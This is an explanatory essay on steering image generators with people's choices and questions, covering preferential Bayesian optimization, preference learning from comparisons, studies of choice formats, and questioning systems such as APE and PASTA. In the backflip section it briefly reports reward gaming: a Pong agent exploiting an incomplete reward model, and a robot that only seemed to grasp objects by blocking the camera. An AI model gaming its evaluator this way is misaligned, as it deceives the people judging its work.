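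*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule called expected improvement to steer an image generator towards a picture that one person has in mind. The rule scores each candidate by its average improvement over the current best, counting any worse result as zero. If one draft is certain to beat the person's current favourite by 0.2, and another has a one in five chance of beating it by 2 but will otherwise be worse, their expected improvements are 0.2 and 0.4, so the rule ranks the riskier draft higher. Ignoring the bad outcomes makes sense because the person can always keep their current favourite.

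Another approach, which Chu and Ghahramani suggested as future work, is to ask the question whose answer is expected to give the system the most information. In the example with three styles, the system could follow the first round by comparing a worn poster with a clean one again, or with a hand-drawn one. On the numbers above, the first comparison would yield 0.28 bits of information on average and the second 0.43. The second was therefore the better of the two, even though the worn style was already in the lead.

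Preferential Bayesian optimization estimates latent utility from comparisons, uses an acquisition rule to pick the next slate, and updates the estimates after each choice. The two candidates with the highest expected improvement may be almost identical, which complicates filling a slate. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) build each slate from three starting points: the user's favourite so far, the most promising new design, and a third design chosen to be useful even if the user had already judged the second.

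The formulas don't account for the owner losing patience with exploration. If she sees a strange poster in the eighth round, she may think the system has ignored her choices and give up before the exploration helps. Exploring is most useful early on, when the estimates are poor and there are still rounds left to use what it finds.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that comparisons could teach a machine something much harder to specify than the brightness of a photograph. The research was aimed at tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

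Anyone can recognize a backflip, but writing a formula that rewards a robot for doing one is harder, because the formula has to turn the positions and speeds of the robot's parts into a score at every moment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a formula that took two hours to write. It multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height, its backward movement and the effort in its joints. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than the one that learned from comparisons.

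That robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to score each moment so that the preferred clips had higher totals. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that the person would choose one over the other. Meanwhile, the robot learned by trial and error to move in ways that earned high scores, and the person compared clips of its new movements.

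Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The evidence is a video, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They had firmer evidence from eight other robot tasks, each with a known score that they hid from the learning program. On those tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. In 2023, *Preference Transformer* had Hopper do two backflips in every jump after 300 comparisons. Its reward model could take earlier movements into account and so keep track of the number of turns.

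The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the program learned to score well on that model without achieving the rest. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Something similar could happen with posters if a system learned from the owner's first ten choices and then searched for the highest-scoring design without consulting her again.

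Their rule for choosing clips was less successful. They trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random, so a sensible rule for choosing pairs may not help.

The person's judgment also limits what the method can learn, because a choice records how something looked to them at that moment. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to be holding the object. Similarly, the owner may pick a poster that looks right on her phone and find that nobody can read it from across the street.

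### One person or many

Who judged the backflip mattered little, since almost everyone would recognise one. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors for most of their other robot tasks and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each goal. Pooling choices works well when people share a goal and differ mainly in their mistakes, because the mistakes tend to average out.

Pooling people's choices on a matter of taste can rank first an option that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of all café owners give a worn poster a score of 2, a bland one 1 and a clean one −2, while the other half reverse the scores for worn and clean. When choosing between bland and worn, the first group picks the bland poster 27 percent of the time and the second group 95 percent. Overall, owners pick the bland poster 61 percent of the time, and they pick it just as often over the clean one. A reward model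 trained on all the choices would therefore rank the bland poster first. Thurstone thought it safe to combine the judgments of a group unless it was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

Data from other people can still be a good starting point. In the example with three styles, the initial 0.6 for a clean design might have come from other owners, and two choices outweighed it. Li and colleagues' system does something similar on a larger scale. It keeps a separate model of each earlier user, gives more weight to those whose preferences resemble the new user's, and relies on them less as the new user makes more choices. People adjusting photographs to suit a theme such as "warm" needed an average of 5.86 rounds to reach a satisfactory result when the system had models of earlier users with the same theme, and 9.54 when it had no models. Keeping the models separate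 avoids the bland compromise, but an owner whose goal is unlike anyone else's should expect less help.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these models assume that the scores stay the same during a session. The experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on that, but *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) points out that modellers usually treat a reversed choice as noise without investigating why it happened.

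A single score per poster also rules out lasting circles, in which she consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. One circle is weak evidence against a single score, because if she likes three posters equally and picks at random, her three choices will form a circle a quarter of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model implies that circles in the two directions are equally likely, so if hers keep running in the same direction, noise alone is unlikely to explain them. She might be comparing A and B by their colours, B and C by their lettering, and C and A by their pictures.

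Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, drop the assumption that a single score can rank all the options, so their model can represent such circles. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models in which a person has several conflicting utilities, which may be closer to what the owner is doing. But more flexible models usually need more data. Ten posters need only ten scores but form 45 pairs, and a model that treated every pair separately could not use a choice between two posters to predict any other choice. For a short session, one score per poster is often a reasonable simplification.

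The models' treatment of mistakes is less realistic. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the difference between two options grows, but a person can press the wrong button however different the options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Suppose that, without this assumption, a click would be 99 times as likely if she wanted a worn poster as if she wanted a clean one. The assumption reduces that to about 16 times, so a mistaken click distorts the estimate of what she wants less.

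Mistakes can also be related to each other. Thurstone noticed that someone in a generous mood will think better of both samples. This has little effect on a comparison, since both scores rise together, but it would distort a rating. He also described the opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, exaggerating the difference. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings. A habit of choosing whatever is on the right is more harmful, because repetition makes the error look like a preference. Shuffling the positions makes this error random again, so it no longer consistently favours one option.

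The softmax handles near-copies badly. Suppose she likes a worn poster and a clean one equally, so she would choose each half the time. If the system adds a second clean poster with a slightly different background, the softmax gives each of the three a one-in-three chance. But if she is choosing between two styles, she will still pick the worn one about half the time. The system will then overestimate her preference for the worn poster, because it treats the two clean ones as separate alternatives. Image generators easily produce such near-copies, which is another reason to vary the slate.

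Finally, she may have no preference to report. The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists extensions that do, the earliest from 1967. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs marked impossible to compare. Ou and colleagues gave 360 people various ways to judge summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs, all with an "I don't know" option. People who had to rank the options without ties chose "I don't know" more often than people with the most flexible ranking screen, which allowed ties, so some of those answers may have meant "about the same". In the versions based on comparing or ranking, the researchers discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers because their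 optimization method could not model them.

If the owner answers "about the same", that suggests the two posters have similar scores or differ in a way she doesn't care about. "I can't compare them" may mean that one has the right colours and the other the right lettering, in which case a poster that combines them would be worth trying. She also needs a "neither" button for when she thinks both are wrong, but the model can use that answer only if its scale has a fixed point, such as a poster she has called acceptable.

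## How many rounds of choosing does it take, and which format works best?

In small studies, people adjusting the colours of a photograph were satisfied after an average of about five to ten rounds of choosing. Researchers who steered an image generator towards one particular picture allowed fifty rounds. These figures are hard to compare because a round can involve one click or several, and anywhere from two to twenty-five pictures. No format has performed best on every measure, though rating one result at a time did worst in the largest comparison.

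### What one choice can contribute

A bit is the information in an answer that halves the number of possibilities. A choice between two posters gives at most 1 bit, a choice from four at most 2, and a choice from twenty-five at most 4.6.

Li and colleagues point out that ten sliders with ten positions each have ten billion possible settings. Picking out one would take at least 34 choices between two, 17 choices from four or 8 choices from twenty-five. The café owner needs far fewer, since many posters would make her happy. If one design in a thousand would satisfy her, ten choices between two might be enough, or five from four.

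These minimums assume that she never makes a mistake. If she picks the wrong poster one time in ten, a choice between two gives at most 0.53 bits of information, and she needs about nineteen choices instead of ten. The figure of nineteen also assumes that every slate splits the remaining possibilities evenly, which a system that knows little about her can't ensure.

Her attention is also limited, and larger slates use more of it. Going from four posters to sixteen doubles the maximum information from one pick, from 2 bits to 4, but gives her four times as many posters to look at. Ranking four posters can yield up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, but it takes more thought than picking a winner. Most of the systems below are designed to get more information from each round without making the round much harder.

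### From breeding pictures to searching a grid

The earliest systems borrowed their procedure from animal breeding. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew a branching figure and several slightly mutated copies. He picked the copy he liked, and the program drew mutants of that one. This method became known as interactive evolution, and Karl Sims used it in 1991 to breed abstract pictures.

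The task is very simple, but the mutations are random and a basic breeding program keeps no estimate of what the person wants. Many of its offspring are therefore useless, and people tire before they reach anything good. Picbreeder, a later website, spread the work by letting visitors continue from pictures that other people had bred. That helps someone who is happy to discover an attractive picture, but the café owner would still have to find one that was already partway to what she wants.

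Interactive evolution also makes the person wait while the computer draws each generation. Marks, Andalman and colleagues (1997), in *Design Galleries*, noted that this made it unusable for graphics that are slow to draw, so they had the computer make all the pictures in advance. To help someone light a three-dimensional scene, their program generated several thousand random lights and dropped those that left the scene nearly dark. It then built a collection by repeatedly adding the light whose effect differed most from its closest match in the collection so far. The program had to measure how different two pictures looked, but not how good they were.

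The finished gallery held 584 lights in three levels. The user saw eight pictures, clicked one to see eight similar ones, and clicked again for eight more. For one scene, the full-size pictures took about five hours to compute, but the user only had to recognise a good one. The weakness is that the gallery is fixed, so clicking doesn't produce a better light if none of the 584 is right. The more settings a design has, the more thinly any gallery covers them.

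In 2007, Eric Brochu and colleagues returned to choosing pictures based on the person's answers, this time with a model of what the person wanted. Their system used preferential Bayesian optimization to design the surface appearance of materials. In each round, the user chose between their favourite so far and the design with the highest expected improvement. Choosing between two designs is very easy, but the method takes many rounds.

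*Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) replaced pairwise comparisons with a slider. One end showed the favourite so far, the other showed the most promising new design, and the positions in between blended their settings. The person moved the slider until the picture looked best. This takes slightly more effort than comparing two designs, but the person can choose a design that neither end showed. The slider reached good results in fewer rounds than comparisons did, both in simulations and with online workers. Koyama and colleagues assumed that these workers shared one taste and differed only by random error, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the slider would find one person's goal.

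*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) extended the search from a line to a flat grid of twenty-five pictures, with the favourite so far in the centre. One direction leads towards the design with the highest expected improvement, and the system picks a second direction, at right angles to the first, that also looks promising. Clicking a picture zooms in on the designs around it, and the round ends after four clicks. A third direction should in theory make the search faster still, but people can't take in a three-dimensional set of pictures at a glance.

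In simulations, the grid needed fewer rounds than the slider on every test. Grids chosen by the optimizer were no better than randomly oriented ones for the first round with five settings, or for the first ten rounds of a harder test with twenty settings. The model has almost no information about what a person wants until they have made some choices.

Six people then used the grid to adjust twelve colour settings and make photographs that would appeal to their friends on social media. On average, they first said they were satisfied after 5.36 rounds. This excludes one task in which a participant never pressed the button to say so because the original photograph already looked fine. The average search took about 21 clicks and, at 14.8 seconds per round, about 80 seconds. There was no comparison group, and people who want a photo to look nice may be easy to satisfy.

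One participant reported choosing pictures "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". The model assumes a fixed goal, so Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard earlier choices.

The grid also needs settings that change smoothly, so it could adjust the colours of her poster but not choose its typeface or layout. It is a poor fit for sound, because listeners can't take in twenty-five options at once. The one self-described expert among the participants wanted to move the sliders directly as well as use the grid. Koyama and Goto later built a version for such people in *BO as Assistant*, where the designer works with the usual sliders while the optimizer offers suggestions in the background.

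### Six formats compared

Ou and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of formats, in a study written in 2022 and published in 2026. They recruited 635 people online, of whom 360 passed the quality checks. Half of these 360 tuned summaries of three news articles, using settings that controlled length and randomness. The other half tuned the colours of three photographs. Each person used one of six formats, so each format had thirty people per task.

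| Format | What the person did each round |
|---|---|
| Single rating | Rated one result with a slider |
| Pair | Chose the better of two results, or called them equal |
| Several ratings | Rated several results, each with its own slider |
| Strict ranking | Put several results in order, without ties |
| Ranking with ties | Put several results in order, with ties allowed |
| Ranking with distances | Placed several results on a ladder of labelled steps up to "excellent", with ties and gaps allowed |

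The first four rounds showed results from scattered settings. After that, an optimizer chose what to show, and people could stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of twenty rounds. The researchers recorded the time taken and the number of rounds, ties and "I don't know" answers, and asked people how satisfied they were. They also tracked how good the results seemed, using either people's ratings or the latent utility that the optimizer inferred.

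With both summaries and photographs, people who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two or rated several at once. The pair and list formats mostly took similar numbers of rounds. A round took longer with a list than with a pair because there was more to judge, but the time per item was about the same.

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances over the other list formats. It produced the most ties and few "I don't know" answers. An ordinary ranking shows only which result is best within one round. If the steps have labels, the person can rate the best result of the third round "good" and the best of the ninth "excellent", so the model can compare results across rounds and the person can see whether they are improving.

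They overstate their evidence for better results. They write that ranking with distances produced higher utility than every other format in both tasks, but their statistics support this only for photographs. For summaries, inferred utility was significantly higher with pairs, and the other two ranking formats did about as well as ranking with distances. Inferred utility is also hard to compare across formats, because the optimizer calculates it from different kinds of answers in each one. A format could raise the number simply by giving the model different data.

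The researchers measured satisfaction the same way for everyone, and it did not differ reliably between ranking with distances and comparing pairs in either task. For photographs, satisfaction was about 60 out of 100 with ranking and 58 with pairs. People tuning photographs felt they had given clearer feedback when they ranked with distances (83, compared with 69 for pairs), but people tuning summaries noticed no such difference.

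For the café owner, this leaves the choice between pairs and lists fairly open. Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when decisions should be quick, and lists when the system can ask only a few times. Ranking a list suits her if each new slate takes a minute to generate, though she may prefer to keep choosing between pairs if drafts appear instantly. The study gives little reason to have her rate posters one by one.

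### Fifty rounds towards one picture

The photographs in these studies were adjusted with between five and twelve sliders, which modern image generators don't have. Rajagopalan and colleagues built MultiBO for people who have generated a picture close to the one they want but can't get closer by rewording the prompt. They can still tell which of several new pictures is closer.

Their first problem was deciding what to search. The image generator they used, SDXL, takes fifty steps to make a picture and represents the unfinished picture at each step as roughly 16,000 numbers. Bayesian optimization works badly with more than about twenty settings, so searching all these numbers directly would be impractical.

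MultiBO works instead on the generator's self-attention layers, where the generator relates each part of the unfinished picture to every other part and updates it accordingly. The numbers called queries and keys mainly affect where things go in the picture, while those called values affect colours and textures. MultiBO warps all of them much as an image editor warps a photograph. It can shift, stretch, rotate or slant the whole arrangement, then bend it locally around nine control points. A short list of numbers describes each warp, and the optimizer searches over possible lists.

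MultiBO warps the layers only during the first fifth of the steps, when the picture can still change a lot. It leaves the early layers alone because changing them often destroyed all resemblance to the starting picture. Changing only the last few layers had hardly any effect.

A round then works as follows:

1. MultiBO generates four pictures, each with a different warp.
2. The person picks the closest to what they want, or several if they are equally good or each gets something different right.
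3. The model updates its estimate of how satisfying each possible warp would be, using the softmax formula when there is one winner.
4. It finds the warp with the highest expected improvement, and places four new candidates between this warp and the best one so far.
5. It nudges each candidate in the directions that currently affect the estimate most, so that the next four pictures don't look alike.

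After fifty rounds, the person has looked at 200 pictures. If they picked one each time, their choices carried at most 100 bits.

In Rajagopalan and colleagues' test of MultiBO, a person chose a target image and a starting picture that resembled it. The researchers compared the final picture with the target using LPIPS, an automatic score of how different two pictures look, on which lower is better. MultiBO scored 0.55. A method that steered the generator using the target itself scored 0.20, which the researchers treat as the best possible result, so MultiBO still had considerable room to improve.

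They also replaced the person with automatic scores, always choosing the picture that scored closest to the target. When they used LPIPS to choose, the final pictures scored 0.59 on LPIPS, slightly worse than with a person. CLIP, which compares the content of two pictures, also did worse than the person on its own measure (0.925 compared with 0.936, where higher is better). Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people notice things the scores don't capture, and move their attention between the whole scene and small details as the search goes on. Another possible reason is that picking the closest picture in every round isn't necessarily the best way to end up closest after fifty rounds.

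The person and the scores differed little on these numbers, but volunteers saw larger differences. Thirty volunteers picked the two methods whose results came closest to the target, and any method outside a volunteer's top two counted as third. MultiBO with a person had the best average rank, 1.31, followed by MultiBO with LPIPS at 2.36. The version of DEMON, an older method, that lets a person choose averaged 2.67, and its progress stalled after about thirty rounds. Methods that optimized general scores of beauty or popularity did worse still, as one would expect, since they weren't optimizing for the target.

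The researchers also varied the number of pictures shown in each round. LPIPS was 0.68 with two pictures, 0.55 with four, 0.54 with six and 0.64 with ten. A choice from ten could in principle give more information than a choice from four, but people apparently chose less reliably when they had so much to look at. The twenty-five pictures in Koyama's grid may be easier to handle because neighbours differ only slightly and the colours change steadily across the screen. MultiBO's pictures have no such order and can differ in many ways at once. Four to six drafts per round is therefore a reasonable starting point for a poster generator, although one test on one system can't settle the number.

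The experiment's main limit is that the goal was a finished picture. Rajagopalan and colleagues introduce their method with a woman who wants an image of the street where she grew up, but a childhood memory is much less definite than a target image, and the café owner's wish for a poster that feels like her place is less definite still. The results show that choices can convey a known goal to a generator when words no longer can, but not how well the method would serve someone who is still working out what she wants.

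The search sometimes stalled even when the user had a definite target. Once all four pictures were about equally close to the target, or equally far from it, the user's choice gave the model very little information. Warping may also be unable to produce some targets, in which case more rounds won't help and the user would do better to change the prompt or edit the picture themselves.

### Starting from earlier users' choices

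Much of the effort in these searches goes into the first few rounds, when the model has no data about the person. Meta-PO, the system by Li and colleagues that keeps a separate model of each earlier user, is designed to skip that stage.

Its first slate draws on models of the earlier users, all with equal weight. After that, models that would have predicted the new user's choices gain influence, and the others lose it. In the main study, the earlier users as a group had full influence for three rounds before the system phased them out.

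The study had 36 participants in three groups of twelve. They all adjusted the twelve colour settings from Koyama's study by picking one photograph from twenty-five in each round. The first group started from scratch and edited photographs to fit themes such as "warm" or "blue hour". Their 192 sessions became the stored models. The other two groups used these models, the second with the same themes and the third with new ones such as "vintage" and "winter". Participants saw no examples of the themes, so they decided for themselves what "warm" should look like.

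The second group needed fewer rounds than the first, as the previous section reported. The third group averaged 7.41 rounds, so models of people with other themes still helped, though less. These averages understate the benefit because they leave out attempts where the person was still dissatisfied after fifteen rounds. That happened in 23 percent of attempts in the first group, but only 3 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third. If each failure counts as fifteen rounds, the averages become roughly 10.8 for the first group and 6.1 for the second.

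Koyama's original grid took 5.36 rounds, but each round in that study took four clicks and the participants had an easier goal, so the round counts don't show that it was as fast as Meta-PO.

| Study | Aim | Task in each round | Average rounds | Total picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyama and colleagues, 2020 | An appealing photo | Four picks from a zooming grid | 5.36 | About 21 |
| Li and colleagues, from scratch | A photo that fits a theme | One pick from 25 | 9.54 | 9.54 |
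| Li and colleagues, earlier users with the same theme | A photo that fits a theme | One pick from 25 | 5.86 | 5.86 |
| Li and colleagues, earlier users with other themes | A photo that fits a theme | One pick from 25 | 7.41 | 7.41 |
| Rajagopalan and colleagues | A match with a target image | One or more picks from 4 | 50 (fixed) | 50 or more |

A pilot study found a similar result with ten people who set the lighting of a room in virtual reality. The four who started from scratch needed 6.85 rounds on average. The six who used those four people's models needed 4.05 for the same themes and 5.33 for new ones. The researchers ran no statistical tests on such small groups, but the result suggests that models from even a few earlier users can help when a design has only seven settings.

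Models stored from earlier users can also slow a new user's search. Li and colleagues warn that if most of these models come from people who wanted a warm look, the system may make poor suggestions to someone who wants a cold or high-contrast one, and the search could take longer than starting from scratch. They propose detecting such cases early and dropping the misleading models, but have not yet built this. The new themes in their study resembled the old ones in style, so it isn't clear how well the system would work for a goal unlike any it has stored.

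A slower search would at least alert the owner that something was wrong, but she might not notice if earlier users' choices changed what she wanted. Suppose most café owners before her chose pale, tidy posters. Her first slates will include more posters like these, and if she has no definite goal yet, she may pick one, like it and stop after four rounds. The study would count this as a fast success. Its participants had only the word "warm" to guide them, so they too may have formed their idea of it partly from what the system showed them.

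In the main study, both groups that used stored models were more satisfied than the group that started from scratch, but satisfaction ratings can't show whether they found their own goal sooner or readily adopted someone else's. Comparing the finished pictures would help. If people who start from earlier users' choices adjust the same photograph in more similar ways than people who start from scratch, the system is probably saving some rounds by steering them towards a common look.

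## Can the system find out faster by asking questions?

When the café owner picks one poster from a slate, the system has to guess what she liked about it, and it may need several more rounds to work out that it was the rough paper and not the colours. Asking whether the poster should look painted, printed or photographed settles one point directly. In the largest study of this approach, people who answered questions needed fewer drafts than people who rewrote their own prompts. But the main studies have not compared asking questions with having people choose between whole drafts, so it isn't known which is faster.

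### From fixed questions to written ones

Interface researchers have long held that a question should be useful enough to justify the user's effort in answering it. In 1999, Eric Horvitz recommended that software ask users about key uncertainties in their goals, but only after weighing how disruptive the interruption would be. A few years later, Craig Boutilier treated a series of questions as a single decision problem, because an answer that is of little use by itself may lead to a better question.

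These methods needed someone to define the possible questions in advance, but a language model can write its own. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation, in which a language model does this to find out what a person wants. Meera Hahn and colleagues applied the idea to image generators in 2024. Their system turned a prompt into a belief graph, an editable diagram of the things in the picture and their properties, and asked about the parts that the prompt had left open.

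People still had to answer in words, which the café owner finds hard. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) therefore showed the possible answers as pictures. They also gave their system, APE, a rule for choosing the next question.

### How APE chooses a question

APE keeps a list of decisions about the picture, such as "lighting: golden hour". The list starts with whatever the prompt states. A language model reads the list and proposes features that are still undecided and would matter for this picture. For example, a portrait might lead to a question about facial expression, while a landscape would not.

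The language model then writes several complete descriptions of pictures the user might have in mind, all consistent with the list so far. APE uses these to estimate how likely each answer is. If seven out of ten descriptions of a café poster call for a painted look, the probability of "painted" is 0.7. Each possible question gets the score

α × H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here p is the probability of each answer, and H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. Entropy is zero if the answer is certain and highest if all answers are equally likely. The weight α represents how much the feature affects whether the picture matches what the user wants.

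Suppose APE is considering two questions about the café poster:

| Question | Estimated answers | Entropy | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should it look? | Painted 0.7, photographed 0.2, printed 0.1 | 1.16 bits | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| What colour is the border? | Four colours, 0.25 each | 2.00 bits | 0.3 | 0.60 |

The border colour is harder to guess, but a wrong guess would do less damage, so APE asks about the look first.

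APE then generates one picture for each answer. To keep other differences small, all the pictures use the same random seed, the number that sets the generator's starting noise, and their prompts differ only in the feature in question. The owner clicks on a picture, or chooses "Other" and types her own answer. APE adds the answer to a list that she can see and edit. When she asks for a draft, the language model turns the whole list into a prompt suited to the image generator.

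Clicking one of five pictures gives APE no more information than a choice from any other set of five. But the click takes less guesswork to interpret, because the feature the pictures were meant to show is already known.

But the rule can miss useful questions, because entropy measures the language model's uncertainty, and the model may be confident and wrong. If all ten descriptions include a coffee cup, the entropy is zero and APE won't ask whether the owner wants one. The rule also treats an answer as final, whereas the choice models used in preferential Bayesian optimization allow for mistaken answers.

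### What the tests of APE found

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with user simulators, language models that answered up to fifteen questions on behalf of a person. For DesignBench, a benchmark of thirty everyday pictures from Hahn's team, the simulated user could see a target image and was meant to represent someone who has visual preferences but can't put them into words. For the 29 professional design tasks from a second benchmark, IDEA-Bench, the simulated user had a written description of the goal.

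The researchers compared APE with the original prompt, with a language model that rewrote the prompt without asking anything, and with a simpler system that asked questions but had no scoring rule. One of their measures was DINOv2, an automatic score of how similar the result is to the reference image:

| Method | DesignBench | IDEA-Bench | IDEA-Bench posters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.664 | 0.471 | 0.319 |
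| Automatic rewriting | 0.668 | 0.513 | 0.465 |
| Simpler questioning | 0.676 | 0.596 | 0.548 |
| APE | 0.679 | 0.613 | 0.586 |

On DesignBench, the benchmark that comes closest to tacit aesthetic intent, APE improved similarity by only 0.015 over the original prompt, far less than the margins of error. The gain on IDEA-Bench was much larger, at 30 percent, but Wen and colleagues had generated its reference images from written prompts. Words were therefore enough to specify the goal, which makes it an easier case for a system that collects answers as words. There may also have been less to gain on DesignBench, because the original prompts already produced closer matches there.

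Most of the benefit seems to come from asking questions at all, since the simpler system achieved about four-fifths of APE's improvement on DesignBench and almost nine-tenths on IDEA-Bench. APE did better in the early rounds, which matters if people stop after a few questions. For posters, the simpler system scored slightly higher on DreamSim, another measure of similarity (0.605 against 0.592), but with only about three tasks in each design category, neither result is strong evidence.

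The results were more favourable in the study with people. Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people online and gave each a task such as designing a poster for an event or picturing an ideal room. Participants had up to fifteen minutes; half used APE and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Ratings of how well the system had served their intentions were 19.8 percent higher with APE (21.84 out of 28, compared with 18.23).

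This figure only partly measures how well the pictures matched what people wanted. Only one of the eight statements they rated says outright whether the image matched their aim. Most of the others concern the help they received, such as whether the system "helped me clarify what I wanted from the image". People who have just answered a series of questions are likely to agree with that, whatever they think of the picture.

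People using APE generated an average of 4.88 images before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for those who wrote their own prompts. They also answered between ten and eleven questions each. Making about ten clicks to avoid about three drafts is worthwhile if drafts are slow to generate and the pictures that illustrate the answers are fast. Using APE didn't make the task feel significantly harder or easier. Participants found 53 percent of the questions useful.

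Among people who wrote their own prompts, frequent users of image generators gave higher ratings than occasional users (19.73 compared with 17.56). With APE, the two groups' ratings were almost identical. APE may make up for a lack of prompting skill, but the statistical test for this effect was not significant. The study also had no group that used the simpler questioning system, so it can't show whether the scoring rule made any difference to people.

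### Training an assistant to ask

Although the two questioning systems nearly tied, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between good and bad questions. It defines a question's value as how much the user can expect the result to improve once the system has the answer. In a picture of a family at breakfast, the type of wood in the table is usually trivial, but it matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

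They trained a small language model on this principle, starting from very detailed descriptions of photographs. For each photograph, they hid between one and fifteen details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. It earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description.

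When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it couldn't ask any questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14 percent, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses. If the trained assistant could choose when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early.

The researchers then had 76 people describe photographs to the trained and untrained assistants. People could stop whenever they liked, and they answered fewer questions from the trained assistant (2.81 per picture, compared with 4.90). They also finished about a minute and a half sooner with it, even though its questions were longer and drew longer answers. With both assistants, the final images matched the photographs slightly better than those from the first prompt. On a similarity scale where 1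 is a perfect match, the gain was 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one.

These people could look at the photograph the whole time, and half of them wrote first prompts of more than about 74 words, but they still left things out. Questions helped by drawing their attention to details they could describe but hadn't thought to mention. The café owner probably has some requirements of that kind, such as leaving room for the opening hours. A question in words will help less with the part of the poster she can't describe.

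### PASTA and questions made of pictures

A system can also learn to ask using only pictures. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, PASTA, built at Google. In each of five rounds, the user sees sixteen images in four columns and picks the column with the best one. Each column comes from a different expansion of the user's prompt, but the user sees only the images.

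To fill a slate, a language model writes 25 possible prompts in five categories, such as rewording the request or adding detail. Another model scores each prompt, and PASTA shows the images from the four best, with no more than one from any category. The score estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the session, given everything chosen so far. In principle, this lets PASTA show a less attractive slate early on if the user's choice from it will lead to better images later. Many of the earlier systems used expected improvement, which accounts only for the next round.

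PASTA scores a slate by averaging the scores of its four prompts. This average doesn't measure how informative the contrast between the prompts is, so variety has to come from the limit of one prompt per category.

Training required records of whole sessions, but few existed, so about 100 paid raters produced more than 7,000, each starting from a prompt of no more than twelve words. Nabati and colleagues also built a user simulator from these sessions and from large public collections of image preferences. It assigns each simulated user one of several types of taste and predicts which column that type would choose. Its accuracy in predicting the raters' judgments reached about 70 percent, and using more than about sixteen types improved it little. The simulator then produced over 30,000 more sessions.

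Raters tried the resulting systems and judged whether each round's images were better than the last round's. PASTA did better than an untrained language model when trained on the human sessions, and best when trained on both human and simulated sessions. When trained only on simulated sessions, it did slightly worse than the untrained model, so the simulated sessions helped only when added to human ones. The human sessions also depended partly on the simulator, because the researchers used it to estimate how satisfied the raters had been.

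Other raters compared the final images, and Nabati and colleagues report a relative improvement of 85 percent over the untrained model. If this refers to the number of comparisons each system won, PASTA won about 65 for every 35 it lost. With a different image generator and no further training, the improvement was 20 percent, or about 55 wins to 45 losses by the same reading. The researchers could not assign raters to versions at random and tested the versions at different times, so some of the differences in the round-by-round ratings may come from differences between the raters.

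### Interviewing people about their taste

PASTA uses five rounds to learn about one picture, while an interview about someone's taste could in theory help with every picture they ask for. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked thirty people in their twenties to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and then answer 35 questions from a language model. The questions covered the subjects and stories they liked in pictures, images that had given them goosebumps, and their general likes and dislikes. A second language model analysed each answer and suggested what to ask about next.

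The system used the interview to write descriptions of qualities that might matter to that person. It scored how well each description fitted each photograph, then combined these scores with the prediction of a neural network trained on the person's ratings. The system learned from 255 of each person's ratings and predicted the other 45.

The neural network alone was wrong by an average of 0.561 points. The full system was wrong by 0.549 points with the interview and 0.552 without it. There is little sign that the interview improved the predictions, since these two versions differ by just 0.003 points and eight of the nine other designs that Abe and colleagues tried did slightly worse with the interview than without it. They nevertheless conclude that the interview was crucial, because only the version with the interview was significantly better than the neural network.

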